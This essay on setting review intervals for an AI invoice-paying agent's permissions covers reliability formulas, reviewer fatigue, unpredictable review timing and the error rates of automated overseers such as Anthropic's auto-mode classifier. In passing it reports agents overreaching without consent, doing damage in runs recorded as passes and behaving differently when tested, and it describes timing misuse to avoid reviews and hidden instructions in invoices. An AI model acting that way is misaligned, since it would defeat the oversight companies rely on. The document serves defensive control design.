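An incident should prompt a review of every copy of the agent, since the copies share a model and a prompt. The company may also want to act on incidents elsewhere. If another business reports that the same model paid a fraudulent invoice, the company can give that invoice to its own agent in a test system before a criminal sends a similar one.

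**Unusual activity** is the hardest trigger to set. Suppose the forty agents make 40,000 payments a month, four of them fraudulent, and a rule flags all four along with 1% of the honest payments. The company would get about 404 alerts a month, of which only about one in a hundred would be a real fraud. Checking them at eight minutes each would take more than 50 hours, and the reviewer would soon expect every alert to be false. A stricter rule would produce fewer false alarms but might miss some of the frauds.

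A sponsor's departure is easy to detect from personnel records. If the role passes automatically to the sponsor's manager, as in Microsoft's system, the transfer should start a review in which the manager accepts or removes each of the agent's permissions.

**A set number of actions** can trigger a review, much as a car needs a service after a certain distance, but reaching that number isn't evidence of change. If the threshold were 3,000 payments, an agent paying 1,000 invoices a month for a subsidiary would be reviewed after three months, while one paying 50 a month for a small subsidiary wouldn't be reviewed for five years. A malfunctioning agent that made a payment every ten seconds would reach the threshold in under nine hours, which is too late to prevent a large loss but far earlier than a quarterly review.

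### When no alarm goes off

The main objection to event-triggered reviews is that they respond only to changes that someone foresaw and found a way to detect. Record checks may reveal a clearance holder's debts or arrests, but a spy who avoids both might never set off an alert. Similarly, the invoice agent could start making a kind of mistake that nobody thought to monitor for.

A trigger can also fail without anyone noticing. If the link to the personnel system breaks, the company will receive no messages about departing sponsors, just as it would if none had left. It can test the trigger by entering a fictitious departure and checking that a review begins.

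A better answer to the objection is a maximum interval, the longest a grant can go without a full review even if no event has triggered one. It limits how long an unforeseen change or a broken trigger can go unexamined. The five-year questionnaire partly serves this purpose for clearance holders, since it collects new information even when the databases produce no alerts. But it relies on people to report their own problems, and someone hiding a problem can leave it off the form.

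The company should give each of the five claims its own review date and reset that date only after checking that claim. When a sponsor leaves in May, for example, the new sponsor may confirm who is responsible for the agent without looking at any of its payments. If that counted as a full review, a subsidiary whose sponsors changed often might never examine the agent's work.

Slow goal drift is a harder test of the maximum interval. Suppose the invoice agent pays 1,000 invoices a month and at first pays 1% of them without a delivery note, always for a good reason. That share then rises by half a percentage point every month as the agent gives more weight to clearing the queue. After a year the share is 7%, and the agent has made 390 payments that it would have held at the start.

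Nobody has changed the model, the tools or the sponsor. The company has an alarm that goes off if the number of payments without a delivery note doubles from one month to the next. The largest monthly increase is the first, from 10 to 15, so the alarm never goes off. The limit of 3,000 payments starts a review after three months, but in a small subsidiary only the maximum interval would start one.

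Whether that review finds the drift depends on the reviewer's method. A reviewer who reads 50 payments from the third month should expect to see only one without a delivery note and has a 28% chance of seeing none, and neither result would look suspicious. Counting all the payments since the drift began would turn up 60 without a note, compared with 30 at the original rate. The reviewer has to use the agent's first month as the baseline, because a comparison with the most recent month would hide most of the change.

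The company could then add an alarm for any month in which the share is more than double its original level. That alarm would catch the same drift in its third month, but the company would know to add it only after someone noticed that delivery notes were the problem. The agent might instead become less strict about something nobody counts, such as vague descriptions of goods on invoices.

To find drift of that kind, the company could keep a few hundred doubtful invoices from the first month and, at each full review, give them to the agent again in a test system with its current notes. If the agent now pays invoices it once held, the reviewer can read those invoices to find out what has changed. This works even if nobody predicted the change, as long as the old invoices include cases the change affects.

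The time between full reviews also matters. If the company caught this drift after three months, the agent would have made 30 payments that it should have held, compared with 390 after a year. An interval four times as long would allow thirteen times as many bad payments, because the agent makes more of them each month.

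## Calculating a review interval

The company still has to choose a number of days for that maximum interval. Frequent reviews use up staff time, while rare ones let unjustified authority last longer, so the best interval minimizes the combined loss. Engineers face the same problem with equipment such as a hospital's standby generator, which can fail without anyone noticing until somebody tests it or the power goes out.

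Reliability theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with such equipment, has had formulas for this since the 1960s. Kaio and Osaki (1988) call the inspection policy of Richard Barlow and colleagues the most famous. A later textbook chapter, *Inspection Policies*, reviews that work and adds simpler approximations. The simplest approximation shows what an agent's review interval should depend on.

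### The basic formula

The calculation uses four quantities:

- c, the cost of one review;
- T, the number of days between reviews;
- λ (lambda), the rate at which the justification fails, per day;
- h, the harm per day from the failure until a review finds it.

Assume for now that a review always notices a failure and that the authority then ends at once. Reviews cost c/T per day. A failure is about equally likely to happen at any point between two reviews, so it lasts half an interval on average and does hT/2 of harm. Failures happen at a rate of λ per day, which makes the average harm λhT/2 per day. The total is:

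daily cost = c/T + λhT/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives:

best T = √(2c/λh)

*Inspection Policies* derives the same result and notes that it has the same form as a classic formula for how often a business should reorder stock.

This example uses invented numbers for the invoice agent's permission to pay: a review costs $50, λ is 0.002 (one failure every 500 days on average), and a failure costs $400 a day until someone finds it. The best interval is √(100/0.8), or about 11 days. Reviews and harm each cost about $4.50 a day, or roughly $3,300 a year together. With a review every 90 days, the total would be about $13,300 a year, nearly all of it from harm.

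The half-interval is a good approximation here. The chapter's exact equation for failures at a constant rate gives 11.1 days instead of 11.2.

Each permission needs its own calculation. If a failed justification for reading purchase orders costs only $5 a day, with the other assumptions unchanged, the best interval for that permission is 100 days. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly recommends that auditors of AI developers assess each safety claim at a pace that matches how quickly its subject changes. The interval formula weights harm and rate of change equally, so a permission that rarely goes out of date may still need frequent reviews if it is dangerous enough.

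### Reviews that miss failures

Real reviewers miss things. Let p be the detection rate, and assume that it is the same at every review, regardless of what earlier ones missed. On average it then takes 1/p reviews to notice the failure. The first comes half an interval after the failure, and each further one adds a full interval:

mean exposure = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

Putting this in place of T/2 in the cost formula gives:

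best T = √(c/(λh(1/p − 1/2)))

If p is 1, this is the same as the basic formula. The table uses the invented numbers for the invoice agent.

| Detection rate | Best interval | Daily cost at the best interval | Mean exposure with a 90-day cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 days | $9 | 45 days |
| 0.9 | 10 days | $10 | 55 days |
| 0.5 | 6.5 days | $15 | 135 days |
| 0.05 | 1.8 days | $56 | 1,755 days |

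Under the formula, a company with poor reviewers should review more often, but improving the reviews would be worth far more. A company whose reviewers notice 5% of failures could spend $650 on each review instead of $50 and be no worse off if that raised the detection rate to 50%. For $650, the head of accounts payable could spend a day and a half reading payments and the agent's notes, instead of an hour reading a list of permissions.

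The mean exposure of 1,755 days, almost five years, is probably too high because the formula assumes that only a review can reveal a failure. A supplier may phone about a missing payment, for example. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* models failures that eventually become visible without an inspection. If symptoms took 300 days to appear on average, the mean exposure at a detection rate of 5% would be about 256 days, and reviews would find only about one failure in seven. At a detection rate of 90%, symptoms would reduce the mean exposure only from 55 days to 48.

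The cost formula also overstates harm when exposure is very long. For an exposure of 1,755 days, it gives $1,404 of harm a day, although the permission can't do more than $400 of harm a day, because it counts new failures while an old one is still undiscovered. The formula is reliable only when the exposure is short compared with the 500 days between failures.

### How much a wrong guess costs

No company knows its λ, but because the best interval depends on the square root of λ, a wrong estimate raises costs only modestly. Suppose failures are four times as frequent as the company assumed. It should review every 5.6 days but reviews every 11, and its costs are 25% above the lowest possible. The increase is the same if failures are only a quarter as frequent as assumed. A rough guess at λ is therefore much better than copying a quarterly cycle from the rules for employees, which in this example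 costs four times as much as the best interval.

A company that can't estimate the failure rate could plan for the worst case. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* derives a schedule that minimizes the largest possible expected cost when that rate is unknown.

The failure rate may also change over time. *Inspection Policies* uses an approximation from that work, in which the number of reviews per month should be proportional to the square root of the failure rate. If failures are four times as likely in the month after a model change, the company should review the invoice agent twice as often that month and then return to the normal interval.

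The calculation also assumes that a failure does the same harm every day, which isn't true of slow drift. If the harm starts at nothing and grows by $20 a day each day, the best interval is the cube root of 3c/(λ × $20), about 15.5 days. This is longer than the interval for constant harm because a failure does little harm at first. But a late review is more expensive, since doubling the interval quadruples the harm from each failure.

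### When more reviews make reviewers worse

The calculation so far assumes that the detection rate stays the same however often people review. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, which analyses thousands of food-safety inspections, suggests that it may not, because inspectors cited fewer violations the longer they had already spent inspecting that day. According to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, citations fell by 3.2% with each further inspection. If that compounds, the eighth inspection of a day produces about 20% fewer citations than the first.

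Shorter intervals also leave reviewers fewer new failures to find at each review. At the invented failure rate, a new failure has occurred before about 16% of quarterly reviews, 2% of reviews held every 11 days and 0.2% of daily reviews. People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that clinicians missed cancers in mammograms when 1% of cases had cancer, but found the same cancers when half of the cases did.

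These are visual searches, and reading a list of permissions may work differently. But the students in the access-review experiment also had a list that was half wrong, which may be one reason they did so well.

The next table shows what could happen to the invoice agent if the detection rate fell as reviews became more frequent. The detection rates are invented.

| Interval | Detection rate | Mean exposure | Daily cost of reviews and harm |
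|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.80 | 68 days | $55 |
| 30 days | 0.60 | 35 days | $30 |
| 7 days | 0.15 | 43 days | $42 |
| 1 day | 0.02 | 50 days | $90 |

Going from quarterly to monthly reviews halves the exposure, but going from monthly to weekly lengthens it, and the company pays for four times as many reviews. Whether a shorter interval helps depends on how fast reviewers' attention falls as reviews become more frequent. If reviewers notice 60% of failures in monthly reviews, they have to notice at least 35% when reviews are twice as frequent, or exposure gets longer. A company can measure this drop in attention by changing the interval in half of its subsidiaries and planting the same number of false entries in both halves.

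Even if planted entries measure reviewers' alertness well, they may not keep reviewers alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of experiments that tested several remedies for missed targets. The only one that worked was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. These bursts also led to more false alarms, which in an access review would mean removing permissions that the agent needs.

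### Failures that reviewers never notice

The formula for exposure assumes that the next review could catch a failure missed in this one, which is reasonable when the miss is due to chance. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs of one task, so an auditor who ran the task once would have had a 12.5% chance of seeing it. With one run per quarterly review, the mean exposure would be 675 days. Eight runs per review would raise the chance to 66% and cut exposure to 92 days, almost as much as holding eight times as many reviews would. It would also be easier to organise, because the company would have to bring people together only once a quarter.

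Even eight clean runs prove little. For tasks with no damage in eight runs, the paper's 95% confidence interval still extends to 37%.

The paper also records all 32 runs of the damaging task as passes. An auditor who checked only whether the agent passed would have missed the damage in every run, and adding more runs wouldn't have helped.

Suppose a fifth of the invoice agent's failures exist only in its notes, which have lost a rule about phoning suppliers, and the review form doesn't mention the notes. Reviewers catch 90% of the other failures and none of these, so the average detection rate is 72%. If every failure had a 72% chance of being caught at each review, only 0.6% would survive four reviews. But because reviewers never catch the failures in the notes, 20% would survive four reviews, and the same 20% would survive forty more. Shortening the interval or adding a second reviewer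 with the same form would cost more money without catching these failures.

Failures that the company discovers by accident can reveal a blind spot in its reviews. If a supplier's complaint reveals a problem that four reviews missed, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The next review should use a different method, such as reading the notes or giving the same invoices to another vendor's model.

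### Harm that comes before the review

Many failures, such as the forgotten editing permission, do no harm at first. Berrade, Scarf and colleagues model machinery this way in *Imperfect inspection and replacement of a system with a defective state*. A component starts out good, becomes defective while still working, and later fails. An inspection can prevent the failure only while the component is defective.

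How much harm a review can prevent therefore depends on how long that middle stage lasts. The table shows the chance that the harm comes before the first review, assuming the review would have caught the problem and the harm is equally likely to start at any moment.

| Average time from failed justification to harm | Review every 90 days | Every 11 days | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
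| 30 days | 68% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 1 day | 99% | 91% | 37% |
| 3 minutes | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The first row is plausible for the forgotten editing permission, and a quarterly review would prevent most of the harm. The last row applies to an agent that obeys a hidden instruction as soon as it reads the invoice. Reviewing every two minutes would still be too slow to stop many of these payments and would cost $36,000 a day at $50 a review.

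When harm is this fast and can't be undone, the company has to check the action itself, as it does when it calls about new bank details. If an hour of staff time costs $50, the 17 hours of calls a year cost about half as much as reviewing the payment permission every 11 days. The company still needs the reviews because the calls can't show that the agent no longer needs a permission, but the calls don't depend on anyone choosing the right interval.

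### Counting payments instead of days

Calendar intervals suit an agent that works at a steady pace. If one subsidiary settles nearly all its invoices in the last three days of each quarter, reviewers checking every 11 days would usually find little to examine, and the agent could make nearly all of a quarter's payments between two reviews.

The same formula works with actions in place of days. An agent that makes 1,000 payments a month makes about 33 a day, so $400 a day is $12 a payment, and a failure rate of 0.002 a day is 0.00006 a payment. The best interval is √(100/(0.00006 × 12)), about 370 payments. The busy subsidiary would reach that number within hours at the end of the quarter. *Reliability Modeling, Analysis and Optimization* similarly recommends that machines whose jobs vary in length be maintained after a job finishes instead of on strictly regular dates.

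Counting payments is suitable only for failures that come from the work, such as a malicious invoice. Other failures can occur while the agent is idle, such as when its sponsor resigns. The company should therefore limit both the number of payments and the time between reviews, and hold a review at whichever limit the agent reaches first.

### Adding the cost of a wrong "no"

A review can also wrongly revoke the agent's authority. If this happens in a share α of reviews and costs r each time, the average cost of a review is c + αr.

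Suppose that one review in ten wrongly stops the invoice agent's payments, and that each wrongful stop costs $1,000 in late fees and damaged supplier relations. A review then costs $150 on average instead of $50, and the best interval with perfect detection rises from 11 days to 19. If the company can restore the permission within an hour, so that a wrongful stop costs only $50, the best interval is 12 days, which means that making mistakes easier to undo justifies more frequent reviews.

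In a model by Berrade and colleagues, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary replacement, and the new component may be weak or badly fitted. They find that responding to unreliable inspections by inspecting more often can be counter-productive, because it also leads to more bad replacements. The company would run the same risk if it reacted to each doubtful review by switching the invoice agent to a new model or rewriting its prompt, because each change would put an agent with no record in charge of payments.

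### Reviews that the agent can predict

A fixed review date lets anyone who knows it time their misuse of the agent to avoid the review. An intruder who takes over the invoice agent the day after a review has ten days before the next one, and can stop on the ninth. The agent might also know the date, because it reads the accounts mailbox, which may contain the review invitation.

The clearest evidence that people exploit periods when an inspection is unlikely comes from American nursing homes. Inspections there are unannounced, but 74% come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that homes put in less effort just after an inspection and more as the next one approached. Patients' survival followed the same pattern. They then used a model based on these data to simulate other schedules with the same number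 of inspections. In the simulations, completely unpredictable timing saved 10% more lives than the current inspections do, and perfectly regular timing saved 12.9% fewer. They also estimate that extra inspections would save 50% more lives if the timing were unpredictable.

An experiment in Chile shows that people can learn to evade frequent checks. The government bans sales of hake, an overfished species, every September. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, randomly varied how often and how predictably inspectors visited fish markets, and sent mystery shoppers to see whether vendors still sold hake. Vendors hid the fish, or kept it on ice and claimed it had been caught in August. Predictable visits were not effective, and more frequent visits backfired because vendors learned the routine faster. This problem is different from fatigue because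 inspectors could find less even if they stayed just as attentive.

Unlike the fish vendors, an AI agent has no shop to protect, and it can't learn the review schedule if it keeps no record of its reviews. But some models behave differently when they suspect a test, and an intruder has the same motives as the vendors.

Random timing removes the safe period. If a review is equally likely at every moment, with an average gap of 11 days, the expected wait is always 11 days, even just after a review. But failures that aren't deliberately timed also go 11 days on average before a review, twice as long as with fixed dates, because a failure is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. If gaps alternated between 1 day and 21 days, the average gap would be 11 days, but 21 failures out of 22 would fall in the long ones.

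Random timing always adds half an interval to the mean exposure, which matters less when the detection rate is low. For an average interval T and detection rate p, mean exposure is T/p with random timing and T(1/p − 1/2) with fixed dates. Random timing therefore doubles mean exposure at a detection rate of 1, but raises it by less than 3% at 0.05. For the invoice agent with perfect reviews, the company could offset some of the extra exposure by reviewing every 8 days on average, at a total cost of about $12.60 a day instead of $9, or $1,350 more a year.

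Whether that is worth it depends on the work. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle analyse a worker who may shirk on a long project. They show that random inspections are best if effort mainly prevents breakdowns, and predictable ones if it mainly produces breakthroughs. Random inspections therefore suit the invoice agent, whose work is almost entirely to prevent bad payments. Predictable ones might suit an agent that searches for new drugs.

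### What the FlipIt game proves

van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, studied the timing problem as a game between a defender and an attacker. Both want to control something, such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any time by paying a cost, and neither sees the other's moves. A player discovers who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus the average cost of the moves.

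The best schedule depends on what the attacker can learn:

| What the attacker learns | Good schedule for the defender | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing during the game | Equal gaps with a random starting point | At the same average rate, they beat every schedule that draws its gaps independently from a fixed distribution, if the attacker plays in one of these ways too |
| The time of the defender's last move, after each move | Random gaps with the same chance of a move at every moment | The time of the last move tells the attacker nothing about the next |

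If the gaps are equal, the better-informed attacker learns the rhythm, moves immediately after each of the defender's moves, and controls the resource almost all the time. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that with the random gaps, this attacker can do no better than move at regular intervals or give up, so the extra information gives the attacker no advantage.

In simulations, the defender did better by waiting a fixed time and then a random time after each move than by using completely random gaps. When an attack cost twice as much as a defensive move, adding the fixed wait raised the defender's score from 0.50 to 0.72. Nobody had proved which schedule is best against this attacker.

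A defender can also make the attacker give up by retaking control often enough. Suppose that taking over the invoice agent costs a thief $2,000 and that control is worth $400 a day. The thief needs five days of control to break even. If the company retakes control more often than that, even a thief who strikes again immediately each time loses money. The company can afford this only if retaking control is cheap, which is why van Dijk and colleagues recommend systems that cost very little to reset.

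A move in FlipIt always restores control, even if the defender didn't know about the attack. Replacing a stolen key or restoring a server from a clean copy can do this, but a review that notices 5% of failures can't. The game is therefore a better guide to how often the company should replace the invoice agent's credentials than to how often it should review the agent's permissions. The game also assumes that the benefit of control builds up at a steady rate, but a thief who needs only three minutes to steal $93,100 won't be deterred by a reset every five days.

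The company could use the mixed schedule from the simulations. It could wait five days after each review and then give each following day a one-in-six chance of a review, drawn by a program that the agent can't read. Reviews would still come every 11 days on average. An ordinary failure would last about 7 days before the next review, compared with 5.5 for fixed dates and 11 for completely random ones. The five days after each review would remain safe for an intruder, so the phone calls about bank details have to continue on those days too.

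## What review cadence automated overseers could sustain

The 11-day interval for the invoice agent's payment permission assumes that a review costs $50, about an hour of someone's time. An automated overseer, a program that reviews an agent's authority or actions, might do a review for a few cents at any hour. The overseer's mistakes, more than cost, would then limit how often the company could review the agent.

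### Two jobs for an overseer

An overseer can judge whether an action falls within a grant, or whether the grant should still exist. Suppose the invoice agent corrects a supplier's postcode on 3 February. The agent has permission to edit supplier records, so an overseer that checks only actions allows the edit. But the clean-up that justified the permission ended on 10 January, so the agent should no longer have it. The overseer could judge every edit correctly for a year without anyone checking whether the agent should still be able to edit records.

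An automated overseer's judgments of individual actions are much easier to test than its judgments of whether an agent still needs a grant of authority. A company's agents may take thousands of actions a day, and someone who knows the work can often label one as allowed or forbidden within minutes. Grants are fewer, and whether one is still needed may depend on plans that nobody wrote down. Anthropic has published error rates for a program that judges actions, but there are almost no figures for reviewing grants.

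### From a proposed action to a decision

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the steps of auto mode, in which an AI classifier stands in for the user:

1. Some actions skip the classifier. The software lets the agent read and search files, which changes nothing, and edit files inside the project, where the user can inspect and undo the edits. It also respects narrow rules that the user has written, but sets aside broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python program.
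2. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast first stage. The classifier answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
3. If the first stage flags an action, the classifier considers the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

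The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for its own action. Anthropic also tried including the agent's messages and tool results, but that version was worse at spotting overreach.

The invoice agent's overseer could follow much the same sequence for payments and edits to supplier records, but not for reading invoices and purchase orders. The overseer would need more information than Anthropic's classifier, because judging a payment requires the purchase order and the delivery note. The accounting software should supply both documents directly, so the overseer doesn't depend on the agent's summary.

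### How often the classifier is wrong

In March 2026 Anthropic published tests on three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overreach that employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 invented attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
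| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage stopped. The classifier did worst on the set of real overreach, which is the most like everyday work. That set has only 52 examples, so the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

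In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a pull request, and the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the project's history. In another, it treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version that did more good than harm.

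The invoice agent's overseer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the head of accounts payable writes, "Please get the overdue invoices out of the way before the weekend." One of the invoices has no delivery note. The overseer might correctly judge that paying it is risky and still let the payment through, because the invoice is overdue and the message seems to cover it.

Zhang and colleagues got better results from an AI judge in their authorization benchmark, but they gave it an easier task. They had listed in advance which actions each user had not authorized, so the judge only had to decide afterwards whether the agent had taken one. It agreed with a human on 97 of 100 runs. The company could simplify its own overseer's task in the same way. If a clerk approves a daily list of payments, the overseer can tell that a payment lacks consent because it isn't on the list, without having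 to interpret an email.

Some actions are dangerous enough that the overseer should block them regardless of consent. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, including sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or carry it out personally. For the invoice agent, changing bank details without a clerk's phone call belongs in that category.

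### Later tests of the same classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic published more evidence, including the study with paid testers. Auto mode's block rate, unlike the testers', did not change with session length.

In another comparison, a model graded the harm in real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

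This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and anyone who follows that advice will use manual mode for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm in general.

Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

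Two of Anthropic's other figures are weaker evidence for the classifier than they seem. In a test by Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, hidden instructions never succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But they succeeded only 0.09% of the time, on average, against Anthropic's latest models with no classifier, so the result is probably due mostly to the models themselves. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of only 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block, so the Gusto figure could consist entirely of false blocks.

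### Forty false blocks a day

Suppose an overseer with the March error rates reviews 10,000 actions a day, and one of them is bad. It would block about 40 harmless actions a day and have an 83% chance of blocking the bad one, so about 2% of its blocks would be correct. If the company used the first stage alone, the overseer would block about 850 harmless actions a day, and about one block in 900 would be correct.

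The 2% figure depends on both the classifier and how rare bad actions are. If one action in a hundred were bad, about two-thirds of the blocks would be correct.

A low figure is tolerable if false blocks are easy to resolve. In Claude Code, the agent handles most blocks itself by trying another way, so a false one usually leads to a single retry. If an employee instead spent five minutes on each block, forty blocks a day would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. On most days at most one of them would be a real problem, and after a few weeks the employee might release the bad action along with the others. Unreviewed blocks could also pile up, as the alerts about clearance holders did.

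The company's forty invoice agents make about 2,000 payments per working day. If each payment takes five actions, four of them reading or matching documents, the agents take about 10,000 actions a day. If the 0.4% false-block rate held for payments, sending only the payments to the overseer would produce about eight false blocks a day, which a clerk could check in 40 minutes.

Claude Code's limit of twenty blocks suits a coding session that lasts an afternoon, so it would need changing for an invoice agent whose session never ended. False blocks alone would bring that agent to the limit after about 5,000 reviewed payments, or about five months at fifty payments a day. The company could restart the count every morning.

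The daily number of blocks can also be useful, even when no single block is. If the overseer reviewed all 10,000 actions and its false blocks were independent, it would wrongly block between 27 and 53 actions on about 19 days in 20. A day with 120 blocks would suggest that the agent, the invoices or the overseer had changed, and that someone should review the grant.

### How often an automated review would pay for itself

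Suppose the overseer also does the second job and reviews whether the agent should keep its permission to pay. Each review costs $0.05 and has a 90% chance of detecting a failed justification. The other invented numbers are still one failure every 500 days and $400 of harm a day. The formula for imperfect reviews then gives a best interval of about 8 hours.

That calculation leaves out false revocations. If each review has a 0.4% chance of wrongly stopping the agent's payments, and each wrongful stop costs $500, false revocations add an average of $2 to the cost of each review. Including this cost raises the best interval between reviews to about two days.

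Applying the 0.4% figure here is a large assumption. Anthropic measured it on single actions by a coding agent, and an overseer might wrongly revoke a whole grant far more often. The table shows how much the answer depends on this figure.

| Chance of a false revocation per review | Cost of each one | Best interval | Daily cost of reviews and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8 hours | $0.31 |
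| 0.4% | $50 | 17 hours | $0.70 |
| 0.4% | $500 | 2 days | $2.00 |
| 5% | $500 | 7 days | $7.00 |

For comparison, a human reviewer who charges $50 a review, notices 90% of failures, and never revokes authority by mistake should review every 10 days, at a total cost of $10 a day.

In the third row, false revocations account for $2 of the $2.05 that each review costs. Even if computing were free, the best interval would still be about two days. Reviewing more often would make sense only if the overseer made fewer false revocations or each one did less damage. If the company ignored false revocations and ran the review every 8 hours, it would wrongly stop the agent's payments four or five times a year instead of less than once.

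The company could reduce the damage by letting the overseer question a grant but not end it. The head of accounts payable would then spend an hour reviewing each "no", at a cost of $50, while the agent kept working. This would give the company results close to those in the second row of the table, though a justified "no" would take longer to take effect.

### AI-assisted access reviews

In 2025 Microsoft tried to automate part of the second job with its Access Review Agent. In the announcement, Microsoft attributed reviewers' "rubber-stamping" to long lists and a lack of context, and promised focused recommendations.

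According to Microsoft's documentation, fixed rules produced each recommendation to approve or deny, based on signals such as whether the person had signed in, still worked for the company, had recently changed jobs or had access that close colleagues lacked. A language model then turned the signals into a short explanation and answered the reviewer's questions in a chat, but the reviewer made the final decision.

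The product ran once every 24 hours and could handle up to 35 decisions per review, so the forty invoice agents' 160 permissions would have needed at least five reviews. Microsoft never moved it beyond a public preview. It scheduled the preview's removal for 27 March 2026, citing customer feedback, and said it would apply what it had learned to its ordinary access reviews.

The documentation doesn't report how many of the recommendations were right, how many unneeded permissions the rules missed, or whether the explanations helped reviewers make better decisions. The explanations may not have helped, since preselected answers didn't measurably improve reviews in the experiment with 102 students. The closest thing to an accuracy figure comes from Groll's campaign, where experts confirmed nearly all of the software's flags, but nobody counted the wrong approvals it missed.

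Similar rules would probably have recommended keeping the invoice agent's permission to edit supplier records, because the agent signs in every day, its account is active and it hasn't changed jobs. Microsoft's rules also took earlier decisions into account, so a careless approval in March could have supported another in June.

The useful fact is that no faulty records remain, and software can check that without AI. A language model could help when the evidence is in ordinary writing. On 10 January, the clerk might have emailed a colleague, "That's the last of the supplier records, finally." An overseer that read this could have asked the head of accounts payable the same day whether the agent still needed to edit supplier records. How often such an overseer would ask the right question is unknown.

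A company could find out by repeating the student experiment with an AI system added. One group of reviewers would work alone, another would get the AI system's recommendations, and the AI system would also decide by itself. The company would know the right answers in advance, so it could count how many unneeded permissions were kept and how many needed ones were removed in each case. Only a small share of the permissions should be unneeded, as in a real company.

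### When the overseer has the agent's blind spots

An overseer may make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews, especially if one company trained both. In March, Anthropic's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so one Claude model was reviewing the actions of others. The classifier still caught 83% of the real overreach, so their mistakes don't overlap completely. But Anthropic didn't compare it with a classifier built on another company's model, so it's unclear how many of the misses come from weaknesses the models share.

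Suppose the overseer reviews the invoice agent's payment permission every two days. It always notices 90% of failures and never notices the other 10%, which a person finds in a thorough review every 90 days. The failures the overseer notices last one day on average and the others last 45, so the average across all failures is 5.4 days.

Running the overseer every 8 hours instead would lower the average only to about 4.7 days, while having the person review twice as often would lower it to about 3.2 days. Almost all of the remaining exposure comes from what the overseer can't detect, so the company should spend any additional money on a different kind of check.

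Another vendor's model could review a sample of the payments. For some failures, a daily cap on total payments is better because it works even if every model has misread the same invoice.

### When the overseer changes or stops running

The company has to re-justify the overseer for many of the same reasons as the agent. Someone may replace its model or reword its instructions, and even an improvement can make it worse at something. In Apollo's second test, the stronger classifier missed some attacks that the old one had caught. The company should therefore keep a record of every bad action the overseer has caught and retest the overseer on all of them after each change.

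An overseer that isn't running is a harder failure to notice because, like a broken trigger, it raises no alarms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon didn't run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The risk report in which Anthropic disclosed this also describes a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

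Planted actions can reveal the failure. Every hour, the company could send the overseer a fake payment that it should block, such as one to a supplier that doesn't exist. The accounting software would discard the payment whatever the overseer decided. If the overseer failed to block one obvious fake, someone would investigate, and if it missed three in a row, all payments would stop. The company could also use harder fakes to measure the overseer's miss rate, as planted entries do for human reviewers.

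The overseer may also notice a problem long before anyone acts on it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until two and a half hours after that. The invoice agent could send out $441,000 in the first 15 minutes at one $4,900 payment every ten seconds, so the overseer has to judge each payment before it goes out.

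### Who re-justifies the overseer

A person can review the AI system that oversees the agents, so there is no need for an endless chain of AI reviewers. The amount of work shrinks at each step. The forty agents take 10,000 actions a day, which is too many for a person to read. But the overseer is a single program that blocks only a few of those actions, and a person can spend two days reviewing it every few months.

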